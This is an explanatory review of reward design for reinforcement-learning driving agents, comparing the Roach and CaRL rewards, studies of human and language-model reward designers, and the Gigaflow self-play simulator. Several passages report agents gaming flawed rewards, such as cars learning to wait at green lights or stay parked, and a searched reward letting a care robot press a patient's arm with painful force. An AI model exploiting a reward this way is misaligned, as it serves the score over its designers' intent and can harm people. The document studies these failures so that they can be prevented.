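The highest desired speed is 6 metres per second (about 22 km/h). Hand-written rules lower the desired speed linearly to zero as the car approaches an obstacle. Other reward terms cover the car's position and orientation. An infraction that ends the episode is penalised by 1 point plus, in some cases, the car's speed in metres per second.

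The agent learns the mistakes in the rules. On a motorway, Roach slows down for vehicles in neighbouring lanes because the rules counted them as obstacles during training. Jaeger and colleagues describe a second case, in which a route planner picks a lane in advance and the training episode ends if the car strays more than 3.5 metres from it. Roach therefore has to change lanes at preset places, whatever the traffic, and sometimes has to stop on a fast road to wait for a gap. A better learning algorithm would not fix either behaviour, because both result from the design of the reward.

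### Why waiting at a green light paid

When Jaeger and colleagues trained agents on the Roach reward, some learned to wait at green lights. The speed term explains why:

1. While the light is red, the desired speed is zero. A stationary car matches it exactly and earns the full 1 point per step.
2. When the light turns green, the desired speed rises to 6 metres per second. The stationary car now earns 1 − 6/6 = 0 per step, while a car moving at the desired speed would earn 1.
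3. Lights in CARLA are red for long periods and green for short ones, so a car that stays put soon earns the full reward again.
4. A car that sets off may crash, which brings a penalty and ends the episode, so it loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards.

Suppose a light is green for 10 seconds and then red for 30, which matches the 25 per cent figure. The agent acts ten times a second and uses Roach's discount factor of 0.99. Measured from the moment the light turns green, an agent that waits there indefinitely gets a return of about 35 from the speed term. One that set off at once and always kept to the desired speed would get 100.

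A beginner that sets off at the ideal speed and crashes after five seconds, with a penalty of 1 plus its speed of 6, earns a return of about 35, about the same as waiting. A beginner that usually crashes sooner does better to wait, even though skilled driving would earn almost three times as much. Waiting at the light is a local optimum for the same reason as staying in the parking bay, but it is more attractive because the car earns reward for most of the time it stands still.

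Jaeger and colleagues' example shows an agent after about two million training steps. Many of their agents later learned to set off, but the finished policies still drove more slowly than usual when approaching a green light. One slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second before the light and sped up to 5 after passing it. The researchers presume that it slowed to catch the next red light. That would fit the reward, because stopping at a red light earns the full score for speed with little risk of a crash.

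### Rewarding only progress along the route

Jaeger and colleagues designed a reward, also called CaRL, with only one source of points:

reward = progress × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …) − T

Progress is the percentage of the route the car completed during the time step. Each p is a penalty factor between 0 and 1 for a minor fault such as speeding, and equals 1 when the car commits no such fault. A major infraction ends the episode. T is a final penalty of 1 point for a collision or running a red light, and is zero otherwise.

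The whole route is worth 100 points. If it is one kilometre long, a car that advances half a metre in one step earns 0.05 points without a fault, or 0.025 if one fault halves the reward. A car that stands still earns zero, even if it is centred in its lane, because the factors multiply its progress, which is zero. Waiting at lights therefore cannot raise the total.

The researchers compared the two rewards in CARLA on 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with 5 to 21 dangerous situations. They report the *driving score*, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a factor for every infraction. Each agent trained for ten million steps.

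The experiments also varied the size of PPO's *mini-batches*. PPO collects a stretch of driving, divides it into mini-batches and makes one small change to the policy for each. A larger mini-batch averages over more situations, which makes the change less random. Large mini-batches also let many simulators run in parallel, which helps with training on much more data.

| Reward | Driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Driving score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
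|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

Each entry is the mean over five seeds, ± the standard deviation. With the smaller mini-batch, the Roach reward scored 13 points higher than CaRL. With the larger one, Roach's score collapsed while CaRL's rose by 17 points. When each reward uses its better mini-batch size, CaRL leads by 38 to 34, a gap smaller than the spread between the Roach runs. The table is therefore strong evidence that the two rewards respond differently to mini-batch size, but only weak evidence that CaRL is better when each reward uses its better size.

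Under the Roach reward with large mini-batches, the agents did not drive on many routes. A stationary car in the middle of its lane, facing the right way, scores perfectly on position and orientation and loses reward only for its speed. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that small mini-batches help the policy escape this local optimum because their random errors push it in unexpected directions, while large mini-batches average these errors out.

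Another explanation is that the agents had too few updates to improve. The researchers enlarged the mini-batches by collecting four times as much driving before each round of updates, but kept the total at ten million steps, so the policy was updated only a quarter as many times. By the end of training, the agents had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer, so they may have been learning slowly and about to leave the local optimum. CaRL still worked with the same reduction, which counts in its favour. Training the Roach agents for four times as long would help distinguish between the two explanations.

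The learning settings mattered as much as the reward. The researchers kept Roach's reward the same and changed only the settings. With its published settings, Roach scored 22. When they raised only the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the policy, it scored 2, the same as in the collapse with large mini-batches. With a full set of settings borrowed from work on Atari video games, it scored 34.

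### What 300 million steps added

Jaeger and colleagues then trained CaRL for 300 million steps with a mini-batch of 16,384, which took a week on one large server. Its average driving score over three seeds was 64. They reported scores of 22 for Roach, 62 for an agent they trained to imitate a rule-based planner, and 73 for the planner itself. The planner has an advantage because it receives details of the dangerous situations that no perception system could supply.

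The rise from 38 to 64 reflects the combined effect of several changes. The final agent sees 78 metres ahead instead of 30, chooses its own lane between junctions, and has a slightly different network. At ten million steps, the wider view and the freedom to choose a lane lowered the score from 41 to 31, mostly because the agent took wrong turns. The extra training and larger mini-batches then raised it from 31 to 64.

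The gap between 64 and 22 does not isolate the effect of the reward either, because the two agents also differ in experience, view and learning settings. The researchers did not train an agent on the Roach reward for 300 million steps. The collapse with large mini-batches suggests why such a run would be difficult, but someone could still try it with small mini-batches and more time.

### How simple the simple reward is

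CaRL has one source of points, but its designers still chose many numbers by hand. Besides arrival, six events end an episode in CARLA: a collision, leaving the road, running a red light, running a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and moving at no more than 0.1 metres per second for over 90 seconds. The penalty factors are:

| Fault | Factor applied to progress |
|---|---|
| On the pavement or the wrong side of the road | 0 |
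| Away from the lane centre | falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Above the speed limit | falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h over it |
| Predicted to hit something within one second | 0.5 |
| Outside the comfort limits | from 1 down to 0.5, depending on how many of six limits the car breaks |

The last two factors stay in effect for 500 steps, or 50 seconds, so one close call halves the car's reward for that long.

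Jaeger and colleagues say that the reward should specify what to do and leave the agent to work out how. The lane-centre factor does not fit this principle well, because a car that moves halfway to the lane marking to give a cyclist room loses half its reward. The researchers kept the factor because agents trained without it did not learn the concept of lanes and their driving looked unnatural. It is the kind of hint that Knox and colleagues objected to, although it is multiplied by progress, so a parked car earns nothing from it.

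Some faults must also carry only limited penalties. If the comfort factor could fall to zero, an agent that drove jerkily early in training would receive no reward and have no incentive to keep trying, so the designers set the factor's minimum at 0.5. They also set very loose comfort limits in CARLA, allowing a car to brake at up to 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity. They acknowledge that the result might not be comfortable in a real car.

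The reward also fails the audit's ordering check. A car that completes half the route and crashes earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a car that never sets off earns 0, so driving scores higher than staying parked even when a crash is certain. This is deliberate, because T has to be small enough that an untrained agent is not penalized for setting off. An agent trained this way learns to avoid crashes because a crash stops it from earning more points, but it has no incentive to stay parked when driving is too dangerous.

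Discounting also reduces the loss of future reward from a crash. Jaeger and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second. At the final agent's average speed of 16.4 km/h on a one-kilometre training route, all future progress is worth at most about 4.6 points at any moment. A crash therefore reduces the agent's return by up to 5.6 points, including T, which equals the undiscounted reward for driving 56 metres. The loss falls towards 1 point near the destination, where little progress remains.

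The simulator also gives CaRL a top-down map showing the exact position and speed of every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, along with lanes and traffic lights. A real car has to infer these from its sensors and will make errors. The test routes were in towns where CaRL had trained, and the researchers leave transfer to real cars to future work.

### The same reward in a second simulator

Jaeger and colleagues repeated the work in nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic. Each scene lasts 15 seconds, and the simulator gives a score out of 100. CaRL scored 91.3 when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to the car, the best results among the planners that relied on learning alone.

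The researchers first had to fix the reward, because the trained agents drove aggressively and did less to avoid collisions. An agent could finish its route before the 15 seconds were over, and a crash after that barely reduced its reward because it had nothing more to gain. The researchers added a bonus for every step without a major infraction. These bonuses make up 60 of the 100 points available in a scene, and the researchers scaled the rest of the reward down to 40.

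This bonus reverses the ranking of a crash and a parked car. A car that stands still for the whole scene now earns 60 points, more than the just under 50 earned by one that completes half the route at an even pace and then crashes. A faultless drive still earns 100. The reward therefore passes the ordering check in nuPlan but fails it in CARLA, although the researchers added the bonus for another reason.

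They also trained an agent on a weighted sum of scores for progress, time to collision, speed limits and comfort, in the ratio 5:5:4:2, as in nuPlan's own score. Results rose to 93.9 with replayed traffic and 93.1 with reactive traffic, although this agent also trained on twice as much data. In preliminary runs in CARLA, the same kind of reward made driving worse because the agents got stuck standing still.

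The weighted sum is dangerous because a stationary car earns nothing for progress but full marks for the other three terms, which is 11 of the 16 available points. In nuPlan, the agent rarely discovers this early in training, because the car starts each scene at the speed of the recorded human driver and would have to brake to a stop. Stopping is also risky there, since replayed traffic may drive into a stationary car. In CARLA, neither of these effects discourages the agent from standing still.

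Replayed traffic, which does not react to the agent, can also hide a faulty reward. Jaeger and colleagues discuss an earlier agent whose reward consisted only of penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. When other cars react to the agent, the best policy under that reward is to stand still. The agent drove only because it also learned to imitate human drivers and because replayed cars would have hit it if it had stopped.

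### Penalising danger before the crash

CaRL halves the reward whenever it predicts a collision within a second and applies the same penalty in every such case. A more detailed measure could reflect how close the agent is to danger. Three researchers from the 2024 review of driving rewards worked on such a measure and tested it alongside two simpler versions of the same reward.

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, arrange the objectives in levels. Progress and risk share the highest weight, 1. Driving style, which covers speed and lane position, has a weight of 0.25, and comfort has 0.0625. Each breach of a traffic rule carries a penalty of 1 point. The researchers scale most of the scores to between 0 and 1 before weighting them, so that the weights reflect priorities rather than units of measurement.

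The rewards and penalties for how an episode ends are much larger. The car earns up to 50 points for reaching its goal and loses 50 for leaving the road. The penalty for a collision is 25 × (1 + speed/top speed) points, which rises steadily from 25 at a standstill to 50 at top speed, so the agent gains by braking even when it can no longer avoid the impact. Running out of time carries no penalty, because a driver at a busy junction may have good reason to wait.

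The risk term calculates the distance the car needs to stop in the worst case. For a stationary obstacle, it assumes that the car accelerates for 0.3 seconds and then brakes gently. At 4 metres per second, the car covers about 1.5 metres before braking and 4.2 metres while braking, so it should keep 5.7 metres away. At 6 metres per second, the distance is 9.7 metres. For a moving vehicle ahead, the calculation subtracts the distance that vehicle would need for an emergency stop.

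When only the distance ahead is counted, this stopping-distance penalty is 1 at contact, about 0.4 at half the required distance and 0.06 at the full distance. A second penalty uses fixed margins of 2 metres lengthways and half a metre sideways. Each penalty has a weight of 0.5. When paths cross at a junction, the term uses time to collision instead of the stopping distance. If several road users are nearby, only the most dangerous one counts.

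The researchers trained agents at junctions without traffic lights in CARLA, using a camera and a laser scanner instead of perfect perception. The first version of the reward covered only rules, progress and how the episode ended. The second added driving style and comfort, and the full version added risk. The table gives the percentage of episodes at unfamiliar junctions that ended in each way, at half and full traffic density.

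| Traffic and reward | Success | Collision | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half: rules and progress | 34.2 | 42.5 | 23.2 |
| Half: with style and comfort | 64.0 | 35.5 | 0.2 |
| Half: with risk as well | 73.1 | 19.6 | 7.3 |
| Full: rules and progress | 21.2 | 61.9 | 16.7 |
| Full: with style and comfort | 36.3 | 62.7 | 0.0 |
| Full: with risk as well | 48.4 | 38.8 | 12.8 |

The risk term lowered the collision rate by an average of 21 percentage points across three traffic densities, but the car left the road more often. In full traffic, collisions fell by 24 points while road departures rose from zero to 13 percent, offsetting about half of the gain. Abouelazm and colleagues call this increase a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task.

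The trade-off probably arose because the agent learned to steer away from other vehicles to reduce the risk penalty and sometimes steered too far. The final penalties do not explain it. The penalty for leaving the road is 50 points, while the penalty for a collision at half of top speed is only 37.5, so an agent forced to choose should prefer the collision. A risk term that also counted the distance to the edge of the road might prevent the problem, but the researchers did not test one.

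The second version also provides evidence on the dispute about hints. Adding style and comfort to progress nearly doubled the success rate in half-density traffic and almost eliminated departures from the road. The style terms are hints about lane position and speed, much like those in the Roach reward. They seem to help an agent that learns from camera images with a modest amount of training, just as the Roach reward did better than CaRL with small mini-batches. The paper gives no results for repeated training runs, so it's unclear how much these figures would vary with the seed.

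### Removing one term at a time

Three driving papers from 2026 include *ablations*, in which researchers remove or add parts of a reward and train again. All three use human or expert driving data as well as reinforcement learning, so their agents are less likely to get stuck staying parked than agents that learn from scratch.

*CAR-VLA* (2026) starts with a model trained on supervised examples that scores about 88.5 on NAVSIM v2, a driving benchmark. Further training by reinforcement learning with a basic driving reward raised its progress score from 86.3 to 93.5 but lowered its scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time to collision by 1.1 to 1.5 points each. Its overall score fell to 87.2.

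Adding a reward term for the geometry of the planned path raised the total score to 89.7. Progress fell back to 88.2, and the collision score recovered almost completely. Adding a term for the model's reasoning then raised the total to 90.3. Because the designers added the terms in one fixed order, the figures don't show what the reasoning term would contribute without the geometry term. Still, the first step is a clear case of a reward that increased progress but reduced safety.

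*DriveMLP* (2026) tested both removing a reward term and changing the form of one. The full reward scored 90.4 in nuPlan with replayed traffic, and removing the speed term lowered the score to 87.4. The reward also includes a distance, which is passed through an exponential function to keep it on a suitable scale. Using the raw distance instead lowered the score to 50.5, a drop more than ten times as large as the one from removing the speed term.

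The rewards in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) score compliance with rules from the UK Highway Code. The researchers left out one rule at a time and retrained the model with three seeds for each version. The model mainly learned each behaviour from the rule that described it, with little transfer between rules, so a designer can't count on the other rules to make up for a missing one. Giving way and keeping a safe following distance were the hardest behaviours to learn.

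## What studies of reward designers found

Audits and training experiments examine finished rewards, so they can't show how a mistake got into one. Some researchers have therefore studied the people who write rewards and, more recently, language models that write them.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 practitioners how they had produced their latest reward. Of these, 22 had used trial and error, which matches the finding of the audit of driving rewards (three researchers worked on both studies). Seven had changed the reward to close a loophole, and 13 had changed it because the agent had stopped improving. Changing a reward to help an agent improve again can fit the reward to one algorithm, so Booth and colleagues tested whether such a reward still works with another.

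### Rewards that suit one algorithm

The test used Hungry Thirsty, a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can move, eat or drink, and an episode lasts 200 steps. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. After it drinks, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The true score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

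A reward in this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Giving 1 point whenever the agent is fed and 0 otherwise matches the true score exactly. The researchers tried nine values for each number, discarded the obviously wrong combinations and kept 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents under each reward with Q-learning, then repeated the training with other discount factors and another learning rate. For each setting, they ranked the rewards by the true score the agents collected during training.

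The reward rankings barely agreed. Booth and colleagues compared them using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between the two learning rates. A tau of 0.11 means that a reward that beats another at one learning rate also beats it at the other only about 56 per cent of the time.

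The researchers also tested 107 rewards with four different algorithms. Only PPO and the related A2C ranked the rewards in noticeably similar order, with a tau of 0.25, and both did best with the plain reward that matches the true score. With another reward, a deep Q-network scored about 232,000 and A2C scored 107. The researchers had picked that reward for its extreme gap, and in 30 new runs the gap narrowed to roughly 139,000 against 15,000.

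Besides overfitting, chance differences between runs can lower these correlations, because they make any ranking based on ten agents less reliable. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best under a given reward, so some rewards may have described a different task at 0.8 than at 0.99. Changing the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best, yet the agreement between learning rates was about as low. Similarly, in the driving experiments, the Roach reward beat CaRL with small mini-batches but lost to it with large ones.

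Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and judge the results, and once as a training setting that the designer may tune along with the algorithm.

### Thirty experts with an hour each

The same team then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and the ten whose agents scored highest earned a bonus. The first 12 struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four one.

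The program moved the food and water each time a participant trained a new agent, so a good reward had to work in every layout. The researchers calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and compared that policy's true score with the best possible score. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So although the experts had only four numbers to set, more than half submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in some layouts.

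97 per cent of participants added hints to the reward, even though every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward. The bonus may have encouraged this because it depended on the trained agent's score, not on whether the reward was correct.

Booth and colleagues also concluded that 15 of 22 participants (68 per cent) had overfitted their rewards. They counted a participant as overfitting if a reward the person had tried and abandoned beat the final choice by at least 20,000 points under at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with a deep Q-network and submitted one that scored 1,031. The 68 per cent figure is probably too high, because 20,000 points amounts to only four steps per episode and a participant who tried four rewards had several chances to meet the criterion by luck.

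### Scoring moments instead of totals

In the study, most invalid rewards came from setting the numbers according to how good it was to be in each state, which 83 per cent of participants did. Only 30 per cent mentioned that the agent would add the rewards up over time.

One participant considered thirst worse than hunger and having both worst, so they set the reward to 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hunger alone, −0.35 for thirst alone and −1 for both. This ranking of individual states is sensible, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely.

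A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose the food is five steps from the water and thirst returns exactly ten steps after each drink. A round trip then takes 15 steps:

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Walk to the food, hungry | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Eat | 4 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 5 | −1 | −5.0 |
| Whole trip | 15 | | 0.8 |

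An agent that stays at the water earns 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 over the same 15 steps and never eats.

If the 0.3 becomes −0.2 and the other numbers stay the same, the four states keep the same order from best to worst. But the round trip returns −2.2 and staying at the water returns −3, so the best policy is to fetch food. A ranking of states can't determine the best policy, because the return also depends on how long the agent spends in each one. The same problem led the car to wait at green lights.

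Another participant pointed out that an agent would sit at the water to collect any positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, yet still assigned this state a reward of 0.5. The reward function worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite corners, where the walk is longer.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its reward as evidence of the designer's goal instead of as the goal itself. Even a reward that works only in some environments provides such evidence.

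In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass. She prefers dirt paths and doesn't think about lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environments they had in mind:

probability of writing this reward ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces there)

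The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β stands for how competent the designer is. Suppose β is 0.5 and Alice's reward leads the robot along the dirt paths. If she really prefers dirt, this behaviour has a true return of 8, and if she really prefers grass, it has a true return of 2. The formula gives e⁴ in the first case and e¹ in the second, so the evidence favours dirt by about 20 to 1. (The full method also corrects for how well other possible rewards would have done.)

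The robot never encountered lava, however, so its behaviour returns 8 whether Alice is indifferent to lava or dreads it. Her reward is therefore no evidence either way, and the robot has to treat both as possible. When it later encounters lava, a planner that avoids uncertain risks goes round it, while a robot that takes its reward literally drives straight through.

A self-driving car might similarly slow down on a wet road if its designers had tested it only in dry weather. But if it treated every unfamiliar condition as potentially disastrous, it could refuse to drive in the first snowfall, and the designer would again have a car that stays parked.

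### One environment at a time

Designers often find that changing a reward to work in one environment breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment. Their program treats each one as evidence about a single underlying reward. It multiplies the probabilities from inverse reward design, then plans with the average of the rewards that remain plausible.

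In the first experiment, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set the weights for five grid worlds. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Everyone tried both methods, one reward per environment and one reward for all of them. The researchers showed participants the desired path and measured *regret* in new environments, meaning how far the robot's true return fell short of the best possible.

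Designing the rewards separately took 51.4 per cent less time on average across the two experiments and led to 69.8 per cent less regret. Part of this gain could have come from the inference program rather than from splitting up the work, so Ratner and colleagues applied the same program to the single rewards. This lowered regret, but separate design still did better.

Three follow-up experiments, with 80 participants each, showed when designing rewards separately for each environment helps. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. When every environment contained all five, participants had to balance them all at once even when designing separately, and the two methods performed about equally. Separate design saved significant time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, although its regret was still lower.

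Driving might suit this method, since no single road combines every kind of weather, traffic and junction. But the participants copied a path that somebody else had chosen, whereas someone designing a driving reward also has to decide what good driving is. The robots also planned their paths directly rather than learning by trial and error, so the experiments leave out the training failures that make driving rewards hard to judge.

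### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

Designers can also check a reward before training any agent with it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some recorded trips, or gambles between trips, and the designer ranks the same items by their returns under the reward. The coefficient is Kendall's tau, adjusted for ties:

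coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

Their driving example gives a reward of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option, a drive with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks the risky drive above staying parked, while most people would prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of options and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

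Any crash penalty above 90, even 100,000, would raise the coefficient to 1. The coefficient can distinguish between such penalties only if the person also ranks drives with much smaller chances of a crash. It also weights every pair equally, so with 12 trips, which make 66 pairs, a reward that wrongly ranked one crash above a parked car would still score 0.97.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty, most of which Booth's participants had written. Without the coefficient, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With it, they did so 93 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent when they also saw a chart of the two rankings. They also reported a lower mental workload with the coefficient.

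However, the researchers derived the "expert" ranking from the game's true score and used the same score to judge participants' choices. Participants could therefore do well by picking the reward with the higher coefficient, whether or not they understood it.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in the follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad. One of the researchers had chosen the better landing in each pair of recordings, and every participant could see whether the current weights gave that landing the higher return. Six participants also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient.

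Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of tests, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The reported spread implies that nearly all the successes in the group of five came from one person's reward, which almost always worked. A second reward that good would have doubled the group's average. People made nearly as many adjustments with the coefficient as without it, an average of 44 each compared with 50.

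None of the 52 practitioners in these studies designed a reward for a car in traffic. The reward in Hungry Thirsty has only four numbers, and the task has an agreed score, while a driving reward may have a dozen terms and no agreed score. That probably makes mistakes more likely in driving, but real designers have months instead of an hour, and colleagues who can check their work.

### Learning the weights from preferences

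Because setting weights by hand remained slow, Muslimani and colleagues also wrote a program that adjusts them to agree with a set of preferences. In Lunar Lander, agents trained with the program's rewards landed on the pad in 70 per cent of tests, compared with 100 per cent for agents trained with the game's standard hand-written reward.

They then tried the program in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. From 118 comparisons of recorded races, it learned one reward for aggressive driving and one for timid driving. It could change only two weights, and the rest stayed fixed:

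| Reward | Weight on overtaking | Penalty weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Learned for aggressive driving | 2.7 | about 0 |
| Learned for timid driving | 0 | 2.4 |

The aggressive agent collided and left the track more often than the standard one, but it did not finish in a significantly better place. The timid agent had fewer collisions and finished further back. The program found weights to match each style, but the researchers had to specify the style. They labelled the races by measures such as collisions instead of asking drivers or passengers.

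### Rewards written by language models

The search that trained the button-pressing robot described earlier used Eureka (2023), which established a now common way of having a language model write and revise rewards. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the model works from a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and before each revision it also receives a summary of how each reward term changed during training.

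Later systems mostly change how the winner is chosen. REvolve (2025) is designed for tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to quantify. People watch pairs of videos and pick the better one, and the system turns their choices into chess-style ratings. It also passes their written criticisms to the language model. Another 2025 system designs rewards for Gran Turismo. One model describes clips of the trained cars, a language model picks the better car in each pair, and a person comments on the winner.

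*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, compares six such systems on 21 simulated robot tasks. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and most searches trained 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds. REvolve did best in three of the four groups of tasks, and the other systems were hard to tell apart. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices and found that only four clearly helped, including a simple summary of the feedback. When they added a few simple choices to one of the systems, the two resulting versions ranked first and second overall.

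These results are weak evidence about driving because none of the 21 tasks involves a car. The comparison also replaced REvolve's human judgements, the part of the method designed for driving, with an automatic score.

### Whether automation removes the trade-off

Later rounds of the search brought diminishing returns. According to the paper, this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and the language model mainly tunes their coefficients after the first round. To that extent, automation is a faster way to search for weights. The budget of 40 training runs is much smaller than the 343 runs that one hand-made grid needed for three side conditions, but the tasks are too different to compare directly.

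A language model can also write rewards that are not weighted sums, which matters when the best compromise lies where the Pareto front curves inward. People who compare videos could prefer Careful to both Stop and Fast without specifying how much progress they would trade for safety. To reflect that preference in the reward, the model would have to change the formula, not just the coefficients.

Whatever the reward formula, the trained policies still have to be ranked, and the ranking must also trade off the objectives. One search produced a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The task designers' score did not penalise this force enough to prevent it.

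Asking people to judge videos doesn't fully solve the problem either. Two of the researchers rated from video how well robots had completed their tasks, and their ratings correlated with the official scores at 0.78 for simple object handling but only 0.36 for care tasks. Contact force is hard to see in a video, and jerk in a car may be too.

Within each group of tasks, the automated search used the same algorithm and settings to train policies on every candidate reward. The winning reward may therefore do badly with a different algorithm, which is the problem Booth and colleagues found with hand-tuned rewards.

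## What large-scale self-play in driving simulators found

The designers studied so far, whether people or language models, had to choose one set of reward weights before training. *Reward conditioning* postpones that choice. The designer trains a single policy under many sets of weights and gives it the current set as an input. Changing the input after training changes how the car drives, without retraining the policy.

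*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a very large experiment with this method at Apple. The simulator, Gigaflow, trains a driving policy by *self-play*, in which copies of the policy also control the other road users. It runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. In under ten days on one server, the policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres, the equivalent of 9,500 years of driving, and it learned without any recordings of human drivers. The simulation costs less than 5 dollars per million kilometres, so the whole run cost less than about 8,000 dollars.

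### A different reward for every driver

At the start of each episode, the simulator draws every agent's weights uniformly at random from fixed ranges. The table gives the main ranges and the setting the researchers later used in a safety test.

| What the weight applies to | Range in training | Safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | 0 to 1 | 1 |
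| Each comfort limit broken, per step | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Driving against the lane direction, per second | 0.00025 to 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Extra for doing so at speed | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Distance from the lane centre, per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.0038 |
| Reversing, per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.005 |

Reaching a waypoint always earns 1 point. A collision subtracts its weight plus 0.1 points for each metre per second of speed. The simulator also randomly picks how close each agent must come to a waypoint (2 to 12 metres) and how far from the lane centre it should drive (up to half a metre to either side).

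The policy needs the reward weights as an input because the right action depends on them. Without this input, two agents in identical positions would have to act alike, even if one loses 3 points for a crash and the other almost nothing. Training would favour whatever did best on average, and because the average collision weight is 1.5, drawing the weight at random would have about the same effect as fixing it at 1.5. When the weights are an input, the same network can learn a different response to each setting.

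Each agent receives only its own reward weights. It observes other road users' positions and speeds but not their goals or rewards. Some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. The simulator also makes up to 5 per cent of agents temporarily blind to other vehicles and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason.

*SHRED* (2026), which describes a rival self-play system, points out that Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists move according to the same equations as its cars and differ mainly in the inputs to the shared network. The rival system gives each type of road user its own goals, reward and way of moving.

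Some weights also change behaviour much more than others. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran the trained policy under 200 random settings in scenes from the nuPlan simulator and ranked the inputs by how well they explained the differences in the car's path. The preferred position in the lane came first, followed by how close the car had to get to the goal. The collision weight was not in the top six. In most ordinary scenes, a crash brings no advantage, so even an agent with a low collision weight gains little by driving differently.

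### Three million kilometres between incidents

For the safety test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave every driver the cautious setting in the table and put 50 of them in each simulated town. They also removed the random variation in how vehicles respond to the controls, let the policy act more often, and made each car appear 10 centimetres larger on each side. The cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents, which included any collision or departure from the road.

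The paper compares this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in a study of San Francisco. The simulated count is stricter in one respect, since it includes light scrapes that nobody would report to the police. But every other driver in the test was a copy of the same policy, driving carefully, and like CaRL, the policy received positions and speeds directly instead of working them out from camera images. The figure measures how well the policy copes with its own kind of traffic, and is weak evidence of how it would perform on real roads.

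The policy was also tested on benchmarks with other kinds of traffic. On the test routes of the CARLA leaderboard, a public ranking of driving systems, it had a driving score of 93, compared with 90 for the best rule-based planner. On nuPlan it scored 93.8, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier system. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan ignores red lights and strongly rewards progress. Since the policy did well on both, it has probably not just adapted to one scoring rule.

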